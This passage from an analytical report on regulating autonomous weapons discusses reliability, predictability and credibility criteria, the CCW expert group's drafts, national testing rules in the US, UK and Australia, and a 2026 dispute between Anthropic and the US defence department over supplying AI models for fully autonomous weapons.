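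Next, she needs evidence that the army can direct the weapon at military objectives. The maker may show that the missile lands within two metres of the position it receives, but that is little help if it receives the position of a tractor. Suppose the system chose the wrong target in 12 of 600 independent trials. The observed error rate is 2 per cent, and at 95 per cent confidence the true rate in those conditions is no more than about 3.2 per cent. She should also ask what the 12 objects were, because equally reliable systems can make errors with very different consequences. If they were burnt-out tanks, the errors would mostly waste missiles. If they were all school buses, the weapon would have a systematic tendency to attack children, and she should not approve it for any area where buses run.

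She must also establish whether the army can limit the weapon's effects. Limits on area and time help, but she should ask what happens if the link fails or the drone loses track of its position. The number of loaded missiles is another limit. A launcher with six can make at most six wrong attacks before somebody reloads it, and reloading gives the crew an obvious time to check the results.

Precautions are probably the hardest part. An analyst might notice a red cross on an armoured ambulance, or a crew climbing out with their hands up. The law requires the attacker to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected, so the reviewer has to ask who or what would notice such signs. The army could give a supervisor an abort command, or use the system only where scouts have found no civilians or medical vehicles. Scouting cannot rule out a later surrender, so the reviewer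 might allow the system to fire only at moving vehicles, since a surrendering crew has usually stopped.

The reviewer can then approve the weapon for some circumstances and forbid it in others. Her conditions have to reach its users through the manual and training, or the review will have no effect on the battlefield. If the maker replaces the detector, she needs new evidence.

The treaty does not require a state to publish a review or guarantee that one takes place. Ukraine's delegate pointed out in the September talks that some parties to the Protocol have no review procedure, and some states outside it have effective ones.

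### The Red Cross position

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended new binding rules because it thought existing law left too much open. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, they would restrict the types of target and the duration, area, scale and situations of use, for example by keeping the weapons away from civilians. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

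The version of the drone that fires on tanks could fall within the permitted class. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives tanks as an example of military objectives "by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, and it may no longer be one by the time a missile arrives, which is why the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature. The drone would still kill the people inside a tank, but the ban on targeting people depends on what triggers the weapon. If the designers trained the detector to treat soldiers standing beside a vehicle as a sign that the vehicle was in use, the drone might come under the ban.

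The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so one objection is that a ban on unpredictable ones adds nothing. The ICRC responds that some of its proposals deliberately go beyond existing law. The ban on targeting people certainly does, but the ban on unpredictable weapons is closer to a restatement. It might still be useful, because an engineer can more easily design for "people must be able to predict the effects" than for "the attack must not be indiscriminate".

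The prohibition is also hard to apply because predictability is a matter of degree. A drone that searches for tanks may be predictable over a desert but much less so over a town. The requirement that people can explain the effects is even harder to apply, because it could exclude every neural network or almost none, depending on how strictly it is read. An agreed test, such as comparing users' forecasts with results in stated conditions, would help, but the 2021 position does not include one.

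Many military lawyers would object more strongly to the ban on targeting people. Enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets, and a machine confined to a trench far from any civilian might attack only them. The ICRC replies that it can hardly envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk killing people who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police, armed groups and terrorists would acquire them. The risk of such spread could justify a ban even if using the weapon in the trench were lawful. But a maker who can train a detector on tanks can retrain it on people, so banning the finished weapon would not keep these groups from getting the capability.

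Restricting targets to objectives by nature has a military drawback, because an enemy could move its ammunition in civilian lorries. The army could still attack the lorries after an analyst had checked them, but more slowly. The restriction also depends on the detector's accuracy. If the drone labels a lorry as a tank, the launcher will fire on it even if the rule forbids it.

The United States has argued that more precise weapons can spare civilians, so strict rules might lead to more deaths. That is possible, and anyone who makes this argument for a particular weapon should be able to show that the weapon makes fewer errors than the soldiers it would replace.

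### The expert group's text

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014, and in 2016 the parties decided to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an instrument by consensus, leaving open whether the instrument would be binding.

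The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The version dated 18 December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person sets the target parameters, so the definition covers the drone and launcher even though the commander chose to look for armoured vehicles.

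According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained in September 2026 that the revised definition depends on what a system is capable of, regardless of its purpose or primary function. An army that keeps a human analyst involved might therefore still be using an autonomous weapon if it could remove her with a switch. The chair also distinguished a category of targets, within which the system chooses, from a specific group that the attackers have identified. For example, "any tank in the valley" is a category, while a particular column of tanks that the commander has seen on his screen would be a specific group. A missile that picks one tank from that column appears to fall outside the definition.

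The December draft's most important clause on predictability bans the use of these weapons when people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack, as the law requires in the circumstances. It is narrower than the ICRC's position because it covers use but not design. The clause barely addresses reliability, because people can anticipate a known failure rate. A system known to pick the wrong target one time in ten may make foreseeable errors far too often. Only the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, which the draft repeats, would then restrict its use.

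Another clause calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft asks states to ensure this through measures that include the following:

- People in a responsible chain of command assess the legal obligations, especially concerning how the system identifies, selects and engages targets.
- Commanders limit the scale of the operation, including target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects.
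- The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person, including through learning in real time.
- People can deactivate the system in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The system stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Limits on the number of attacks deserve more attention than they usually get. If the launcher may fire only twice before a person has to check the results, a misidentified target can lead to at most two wrong strikes before that check, even if nobody understands why the detector failed. The clause on learning is looser than it may appear, because a drone that kept its instructions but gradually changed which objects it classifies as tanks might not have modified its "mission parameters", even though its behaviour would have changed a great deal.

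The draft uses "should" for these measures and for its provisions on reviews and testing. States should review new systems and any modification with a significant impact on targeting or effects. They should also reduce automation bias as far as possible and test systems, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand what the systems can and cannot do.

The December draft contained neither "predictable" nor "reliable". A July 2026 draft included both, in a clause that also required traceability and explainability. The clause was one of the main points of dispute in the final session. Mexico, Peru, Spain and Ukraine defended it, and Ukraine's delegate called it common sense, since anyone responsible for such a weapon must want it to be reliable and predictable. Others asked how much predictability was enough. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan favoured a qualifier such as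 "adequately". The United Kingdom preferred "sufficiently" and objected that "traceable" normally refers to reconstructing how an AI system produced its output, not to finding the person responsible for a weapon.

Utrecht University's delegation suggested putting the substance of the four terms into other clauses. It argued that other clauses already covered most of it, because "effects that cannot be anticipated" essentially means unpredictability, and provisions on testing and biased data concern reliability.

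The group adopted its final text in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text keeps a definition, the need for human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions.

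Removing the word "predictability" may matter little, because the ban on effects that people cannot anticipate seems to have survived, but removing "reliability" is more serious. The July draft, as the ICRC described it, required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Without that requirement, a state has to derive an acceptable error rate from the general rules on attack, which do not specify one.

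The final text also drops references to design and development. The December draft included a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring systems that nobody could use lawfully. The chair explained that he removed it because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the removal. A state guided only by the September text could buy and store such weapons, although parties to Additional Protocol I would still have to review them.

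### Human control as a legal standard

Campaigners and many governments have asked for "meaningful human control" for more than a decade. The expert group settled on vaguer language about judgement and control, and UNODA (2026) lists an event alongside the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. No treaty rule on attacks mentions human control. Those who think the law implies it argue that legal duties bind states and individuals, not machines, so somebody must be able to carry them out. In one United Nations transcript, a delegate added that control helps to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon violates the law.

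Supporters and opponents of this argument disagree mainly about when a person must make the judgement. Suppose a commander launches a drone that destroys twelve vehicles over six hours. If this is a single attack, the commander can make the legal assessment once, before launch, weighing the total expected harm to civilians against the total advantage. If each strike is an attack, the commander needs some basis for judging every one, including strikes on vehicles that arrive after launch. With a single assessment, the harm expected from a strike beside a school could be outweighed by the advantage of destroying the other eleven vehicles in open fields. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which does not settle whether the twelve strikes are one attack or several. Tight limits on time and area make the disagreement less important, because little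 can change between the commander's judgement and the last strike.

Before the September text was adopted, Türkiye's delegate said that its references to human judgement and control create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct control. She added that a system may act by itself within mission parameters that a person has authorised. On this reading, a commander who authorises a six-hour mission has exercised control, even if he does not monitor the system during it. Other states that accepted the same text presumably expect more of the commander.

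McFarland's 2022 article finds that regulators concentrate on control and hardly mention trust, and it sets out to reconcile the two. The more closely a person can watch and stop a machine, the less she has to trust it, which explains why diplomats who doubt autonomous weapons ask for control. But control does not replace trust, because it relies on equipment and people that must also be trustworthy. For example, if a launcher picks the wrong target in 5 per cent of cases, a supervisor recognises 60 per cent of those errors in time, and her abort command gets through 90 per cent of the time, she stops 54 per cent of the wrong strikes and the error rate falls to 2.3 per cent. The commander then depends on the supervisor, her screen and the radio link as well as the detector.

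Applying a rule that requires human control takes evidence about the means of control. A state's report that a human supervises the weapon does not show how often the supervisor notices a mistake. Assessments against the three criteria can provide that evidence. The supervisor's display should be credible, the weapon should be predictable enough for the supervisor to notice unusual behaviour, and the abort command should be reliable. If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor loses control, and the main question is then how far the army was justified in trusting the weapon to operate alone.

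### What states want, and what the Review Conference decided

A large group of states wants a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called for negotiations on behalf of 39 parties to the CCW, including France, Germany and Pakistan, and three observers. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. These states argue that general rules leave too much for each army to decide. Two honest reviewers could look at the same 600 trials of the drone and launcher and disagree about whether the weapon was lawful. A treaty could also bind states outside Additional Protocol I, if they joined the new treaty.

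ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. They can point out that the law of war applies to any technology and already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A detailed treaty might also become outdated quickly, or restrict careful states while others ignored it. But this position depends on states applying general rules well to machines they do not fully understand, and hardly anyone outside those states can check whether they do.

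Voluntary guidance is a compromise between these positions. The group's 2019 guiding principles are an example, and the September text has a similar status. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, which is consistent with the view that existing law is sufficient. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, wants the group's work to record areas of agreement without becoming a step towards a treaty. Guidance is easier to agree on and revise than binding rules, and an army can follow good guidance without waiting for its rivals, but a state that ignores it breaks no commitment.

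China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper, it distinguished unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. Its criteria for unacceptable weapons included that nobody can stop them once they start and that they evolve by themselves. A ban limited to weapons that met all the criteria would cover very few, and would exclude any that could be switched off after they started.

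The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Because the CCW works by consensus, a single objection could have blocked it.

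The conference agreed instead that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The mandate goes beyond further discussion because the group now has to draft an instrument, but the states that blocked negotiations can also block a binding result in 2028. If the group starts from the September text, supporters of an explicit reliability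 requirement will have to get it reinstated.

A majority of states has more influence in the UN General Assembly. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Such resolutions put political pressure on governments but do not oblige them to negotiate.

A separate resolution covers military AI more broadly. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a December 2025 vote of 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on AI in the military domain. Russia and the United States were among those against. These exchanges could cover the drone that only advises an analyst. The talks on autonomous weapons would probably leave it out if nothing could fire without her.

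Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the CCW. States dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines did this and concluded a ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty stigmatised landmines well beyond its members, but several European states that felt threatened by Russia have recently left it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would face similar pressure, perhaps sooner, since few armies would want to give up a new weapon that their enemies were using.

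### Credibility when states keep their test data

All of these arrangements require governments to believe one another to some extent. If a state announces that its launcher passed a weapons review, a neighbour cannot tell whether the reviewer relied on realistic trials or only on the seller's claims. Even a simple rule, such as requiring an analyst to approve each launch, is hard to check from outside. Inspectors can count missiles, but a launcher that waits for approval looks the same as one that does not. Observers might learn something from timing, since a missile launched two seconds after the drone passes over a tank probably did not wait for approval.

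The December draft encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The United Kingdom's delegate saw this exchange as particularly valuable because it could build international confidence in how states conduct reviews. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September text should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

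Türkiye's reservation would do limited damage, because outsiders would learn little from the source code. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them, so a neighbouring state would learn far more from test results. Training data would also be more useful than code, for example to check whether the developers had included any tractors. But no state has to share its test results either, and armies will want to keep secret any that could help an enemy.

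A state could still safely publish quite a lot. It could report that it ran 600 trials, 200 of them in rain, that 12 ended in attacks on the wrong object, that none of those objects was civilian, and that people outside the project chose the test sites. This would reveal little about how to hide a tank from the weapon, and it would let other governments ask useful questions, such as how many trials took place near farms. Allies could also ask to watch the trials, and they have a strong reason to do so because their own pilots and soldiers may come within range of the launcher.

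A state that publishes its trial results can still report selectively, for example by running five series of trials and publishing only the best one. Announcing the plan and the number of trials in advance would make this harder, and so would publishing how many weapons the state's reviewers had rejected or restricted. If the reviewers have never rejected a weapon, the weapons may all have been acceptable, but other states would have reason to question the reviews.

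Records of a system in use could provide evidence that trials cannot. Utrecht University's delegation proposed that states keep operational logs that would let them review how a system had functioned. After a strike on a farmhouse, such a log might record that the drone had labelled a tractor as a tank with a score of 0.97 and that the supervisor had four seconds to react. But the state would hold the log, and the December draft called only for "internal" mechanisms to investigate possible violations. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which would leave room for outside investigators.

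A state that did not want to hand over its logs could deposit a digital fingerprint of each one with a neutral body soon after the mission. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents. Investigators who later obtained a log could recalculate its code, and a mismatch would show that the log had changed since the deposit. They would still need the state's permission to see the log, and they could not tell whether the system had recorded everything.

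## The criteria in national military rules and testing

The rules a state sets for its own forces determine whether anybody keeps such a log and whether anybody reads it. They also name the people who must examine the evidence before soldiers receive a weapon. The United States has probably published the most detailed rules.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is better known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, and the latest update was in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone by itself. If the army connects the drone to a missile launcher and an analyst selects each target, the combination is a semi-autonomous weapon system, which has to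 pass tests but does not need senior approval. Without the analyst, it is an autonomous weapon system, and three senior officials must approve it. They must do so even if a commander chooses the kind of target, because the directive, like the UN expert group's text, distinguishes a category of targets from a specific group.

The officials approve a weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and test plans. Before the weapon goes to units, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research official's place, and the three examine the test results. Commanders in the field need the same approval to remove the analyst. Approval mainly serves credibility, because the evidence has to convince people outside the project.

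The directive's testing requirements address reliability. Test teams must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and to a standard that fits the consequences of attacking the wrong target. The directive counts decoys, jamming and human error as causes of failure alongside malfunctions, so a maker could not excuse a strike on a decoy by blaming the enemy. But it gives no error rate. Officials must reduce failures to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and they could reasonably disagree about what is acceptable.

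The rules support predictability by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Requirements that support credibility include a display that trained operators readily understand and data sources that staff can audit. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programmes that develop weapons, judges whether the tests of the most important systems were rigorous. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office cut to about half its size, which presumably means it can check less.

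After fielding, somebody must monitor changes in the surroundings, the data and the way units use the weapon, to keep the reliability figure up to date. A new senior review is necessary if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Moving the drone and launcher from farmland to a city would surely require a new review. Retraining the detector every month might never require one, because each version would differ only slightly from the last, although after a year the detector could be very different from the one the officials approved.

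The largest exemption from senior review covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 had roughly this role. The need for speed is a good reason to let these systems fire by themselves, but the review happens years earlier, so speed is a poor reason to skip it. In urgent cases the deputy secretary may also waive the senior review for other weapons, but not the requirements in the separate section on testing.

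Outsiders can read these rules but cannot see how officials apply them. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department still largely withholds information. The working group that advises the reviewers includes only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. An ally whose pilots will fly near an American launcher can therefore learn how it was reviewed but has almost no evidence of what the review found.

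### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Press reports up to early December mention no new version, so the 2023 text presumably still applies.

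The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, which is close to the engineering definition but omits the time period. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The memorandum does not define predictability or list it as a requirement. Controllability, defined as the ability to monitor and correct a system, partly overlaps with predictability but is little use once nobody can communicate with the weapon. If officials rewrote the directive using only these four terms, they could easily drop the limits on time and area.

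A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect American troops, allies and partners if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026). His office added civilians in host nations to the list. Most of these people could not stop a faulty weapon themselves. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

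A later memorandum on counter-drone weapons suggests how faster approval might work. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions, and grant conditional or temporary approval when tests support a low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. No service may repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, apparently of the same document.

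Reusing tests is sensible when the system and the conditions are the same. The memorandum's weakness is that officials must give written reasons for refusing a request but, as far as the summary shows, not for approving one, so an official short of time will find it easier to approve.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. The rules cover AI across defence whether or not it is part of a weapon, so they would apply to the drone while it still reported to an analyst. Each main part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks, and riskier projects go to more senior people. The ministry's reliability principle, which dates from 2022, requires systems to perform as expected within acceptable limits.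 Staff must keep testing for this, particularly when a system learns or moves to a new setting. Another principle requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs, which helps with predictability and credibility.

A British drone also needs clearance from the Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up in 2010 after the Nimrod Review. The authority's approval is more credible because it is separate from the units that want to fly. But it mainly assesses whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and a drone that is safe to fly can still misidentify tractors as tanks.

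*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) compares Australian documents up to 2023 with British and American ones. Australia had published guidance by then, but apparently nothing like the American list of approving officials. Defence scientists and a government-funded research centre produced *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which offers developers a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for a legal and ethical assurance plan. In its strategy, the Australian navy promises systems that act "verifiably and reliably" within the law, and calls for testing under Australian control. Such testing is an important protection because Australia buys many of its weapons abroad and would otherwise depend on the sellers' tests.

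Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, so they must also review the legality of new weapons.

| Duty | United States | United Kingdom | Australia (to 2023) | Criterion it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Three senior officials, twice, for most autonomous weapons | Senior officers for responsible AI; riskier projects go higher | Weapons review; no published list of officials for AI | Credibility |
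| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts | Tests throughout the system's life | Navy wants testing under national control | Reliability |
| Conditions of use | Time and area must match the commander's intentions | Human involvement suited to the context | Army wants machines to behave as intended, even with poor networks | Predictability |
| Monitoring | Duty to notice changes in surroundings, data and use | Regular retesting, especially after learning or a move | Mostly left to a project's assurance plan | Reliability |

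None of the three states sets a general error rate that a weapon must stay below.

### Turning the criteria into rules

For the drone's tests to have consequences, a regulator would have to replace words like "acceptable" with requirements the drone could fail. The reliability requirement can be a pass mark under stated conditions, and the predictability requirement can be a limit on where, when and how long the army may use the drone. For credibility, the regulator can require evidence from people who do not gain from the drone's approval.

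Requirements should be stricter where people are more exposed, and the simplest way to sort uses is to ask whether somebody has the time and information to stop an error before it hurts anyone. A drone that reports to an analyst would be at a lower risk level than one that reports to a launcher. The supervised defences that are exempt from senior review in the United States would often be at the higher level too, because a crew with a minute to decide may not be able to protect a friendly pilot.

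| | Lower risk: the drone reports to an analyst | Higher risk: the drone reports to a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: pass mark | At least 90 per cent of reports correct, and at least 80 per cent of vehicles in the open found | At most a 5 per cent chance of any wrong strike per mission |
| Predictability: limit on use | Any area with tested terrain, light and weather | A small searched area, a short time, moving tracked vehicles only |
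| Credibility: independent evidence | Testers from outside the project choose the sites and check the confidence scores | Outside testers also bring their own decoys and keep their test objects secret from the maker |
| Monitoring | Patrols check a monthly sample of reports | Somebody checks every strike before the crew reloads |

The lower level needs two pass marks because two kinds of error can harm the patrol. A false report sends it somewhere for nothing, and if the drone misses a tank, the patrol may meet it on the road. The trial in which 285 of 300 reports were correct would meet the mark for false reports. The drone should have to pass the test separately for each kind of ground, since a maker could otherwise use many easy pictures of fields to hide poor results over woodland.

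The pass mark for the launcher depends on how many missiles it can fire before somebody checks the results. If each strike independently has a probability *e* of hitting the wrong object, and the launcher holds *k* missiles, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$e = 1-0.95^{1/k}$$

With six missiles, *e* must be below about 0.85 per cent, and showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 351 trials without an error. With two missiles, *e* can be as high as 2.5 per cent, and 117 trials without an error are enough. Each extra missile adds about 58 trials, so an army short of time can load fewer missiles. The weapon with 12 errors in 600 trials, whose true error rate could be as high as 3.2 per cent, would pass only if somebody checked after every shot.

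The calculation cannot show that 5 per cent is the right figure. Somebody has to choose it, knowing that the people in the farmhouse would probably choose a lower one. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but three similar hay trailers in one valley could all be mistaken for targets and hit. The regulator should therefore add a rule that any trial strike on a bus or an ambulance stops the approval until engineers have found the cause.

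Monitoring needs a rule for when to suspend the drone. Suppose patrols check 50 of its reports a month, and the regulator suspends it if ten or more are wrong. If one report in ten is still wrong, as the pass mark allows, the drone will be suspended by chance in only about 2.5 per cent of months. If an update or a change of season has raised the error rate to one in four, it will be suspended within a month about 84 per cent of the time. Over a year, a drone that only just meets the mark has about a one in four chance of at least one unnecessary suspension, so a suspension should lead to a closer look before anyone scraps the drone. The sample must include some reports that the analyst rejected, because otherwise it would measure the drone and the analyst together, and a more careful analyst could hide a decline in the drone's accuracy.

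The regulator must also check that the analyst is still catching errors. Airports test X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans of bags that contain none. An army could insert false reports of tanks and count how many the analyst rejects. If she lets most of them through because she has 20 seconds for each, she can't stop errors in time, and the drone belongs in the higher level even though a person approves every target.

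### Risk-based rules, shared vocabulary and anticipatory regulation

In her 2024 workshop brief, Assaad suggests that regulating trust according to risk may be a good path, because regulators already match their efforts to risk. The drone example supports this. Making the reconnaissance drone meet the launcher's standard would waste months, while judging the launcher by the reconnaissance standard would allow one strike in ten to hit the wrong object. But somebody has to assign the risk level, and an army in a hurry will prefer the lower one. Levels should therefore depend on things an inspector can measure, such as the number of seconds an analyst has for each report.

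The first of the brief's four recommendations is a shared vocabulary of trust. Assaad wants its terms defined for specific contexts, because disputes about meaning are holding up practical work. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a related danger in the United States, where people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably and may overlook risks when they deploy weapons. Shared terms would also let allies use each other's test results. The drone's regulator needs the testers and the maker to agree on what counts as a vehicle, a correct report and a failure. This is easier to settle than a definition of trust, which she can do without.

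Anticipatory regulation means developing rules before a technology arrives and revising them as people learn more. Assaad admits that there are few good examples and that aviation, which has tried it, struggles to keep up. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the June memorandum puts the American directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. An annual review is better than waiting a decade, as the department did after 2012, but a schedule alone doesn't establish what evidence should lead officials to tighten or relax a rule. The department also seems to have missed the first deadline.

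Temporary approvals, like those in the counter-drone memorandum, may be a better way to anticipate how a system will perform in new conditions. If permission to fly a drone expires at the end of October, someone has to review its results in snow before it flies in winter. This works only if officials can let the permission lapse, which is harder when they have to treat every delay as a risk.

Assaad also notes that the law does not require anyone to assure a system's trustworthiness, and she looks for other incentives. Her example is the voluntary safety rating of new cars in Australia and New Zealand, which has made manufacturers compete on safety. Armies can't easily copy this because they keep test results secret and have few suppliers to compare. But a ministry could test every bidder's drone in the same trial and tell each bidder where it ranked.

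### Assessing capabilities instead of weapons

In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) doubt that autonomous weapons should be a category. They argue that designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and that some autonomous functions, such as route planning, worry hardly anyone. They also argue that software that only advises people can fall outside rules on autonomous weapons and still contribute to many civilian deaths. They would instead assess each capability, such as navigation or target recognition, and then how the capabilities in one system affect each other.

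They propose two kinds of database. A public, international one would describe each capability, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. Developers would keep a fuller, mostly confidential one for each system. Its eleven headings would also cover the system's components and the questions people should ask at each stage from design to deployment, and the database would record who is responsible for what. The model is aviation, where crash investigators look for faults and the people responsible at any stage of the aircraft's life.

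For the drone, the developers' entry on vehicle recognition might give the intended use as "directing an analyst's attention" and list farm machinery, decoys and burnt-out tanks among the risks. If the army wanted to connect the launcher, the intended use would change and somebody would have to rewrite the entry. The database would thus cover the drone from the beginning, before the American directive applied to it. The question of how capabilities combine is also a good one, because vehicle recognition and automatic message forwarding are both fairly harmless until an army connects them to a launcher.

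The proposal is weaker as a basis for refusing a weapon. In their facial recognition example, Conn and colleagues ask what "a recognition rate of 96%" means exactly, and whether the software can tell that a person is wounded or surrendering. These are the right questions, but the database doesn't specify which answers would be unacceptable, so the regulator would have to decide that. A developer could truthfully write that the software can't recognise surrender and still have completed the form.

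Autonomous weapons can still be a useful category. Regulators need a test for when their strictest duties apply, and "nobody chooses the individual target" is a workable one even if the weapons have little else in common. CSIS would instead widen the category by treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would include the drone once it became part of such a chain.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department

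In early 2026 a supplier's judgement about reliability became the subject of a public conflict. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in a statement that it would not supply them for fully autonomous weapons. It accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that it would not knowingly provide a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. It said the US defence department had not accepted its offer to work together on research to improve reliability. It also cited the lack of proper oversight as a reason for its decision. Separately, it refused to support mass domestic surveillance.

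On 4 March Anthropic received a letter from the Department of War confirming that it had designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the designation legally unsound and announced a court challenge. He wrote that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. He added that operational decisions belong to the military and that the company's only concerns were its two exceptions.

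The June memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, sets out the government's general position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system troops depend on, or disable or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An army has reason to fear a supplier that could switch off a system in the middle of a war. The memorandum also requires AI to be reliable, so the two sides agree on that criterion but differ on whether a supplier may act on its own view of whether a system meets it.

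Anthropic's claim is too general to test because it doesn't specify a task, conditions or an error rate. A model that is hopeless at choosing targets in a town might be adequate for steering a drone around trees. The claim also concerns the model, while the directive's reviewers would assess the whole weapon. But a maker that argues against a sale of its own product is easier to believe than one that praises the product, even if the maker also gains a reputation for caution. A rule that stops makers from blocking use should at least keep their knowledge of a system's faults available. For instance, a supplier could submit a written list of the system's known limits, and the officials who approve the weapon would have to answer each one in writing.

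### Against whom, and for what

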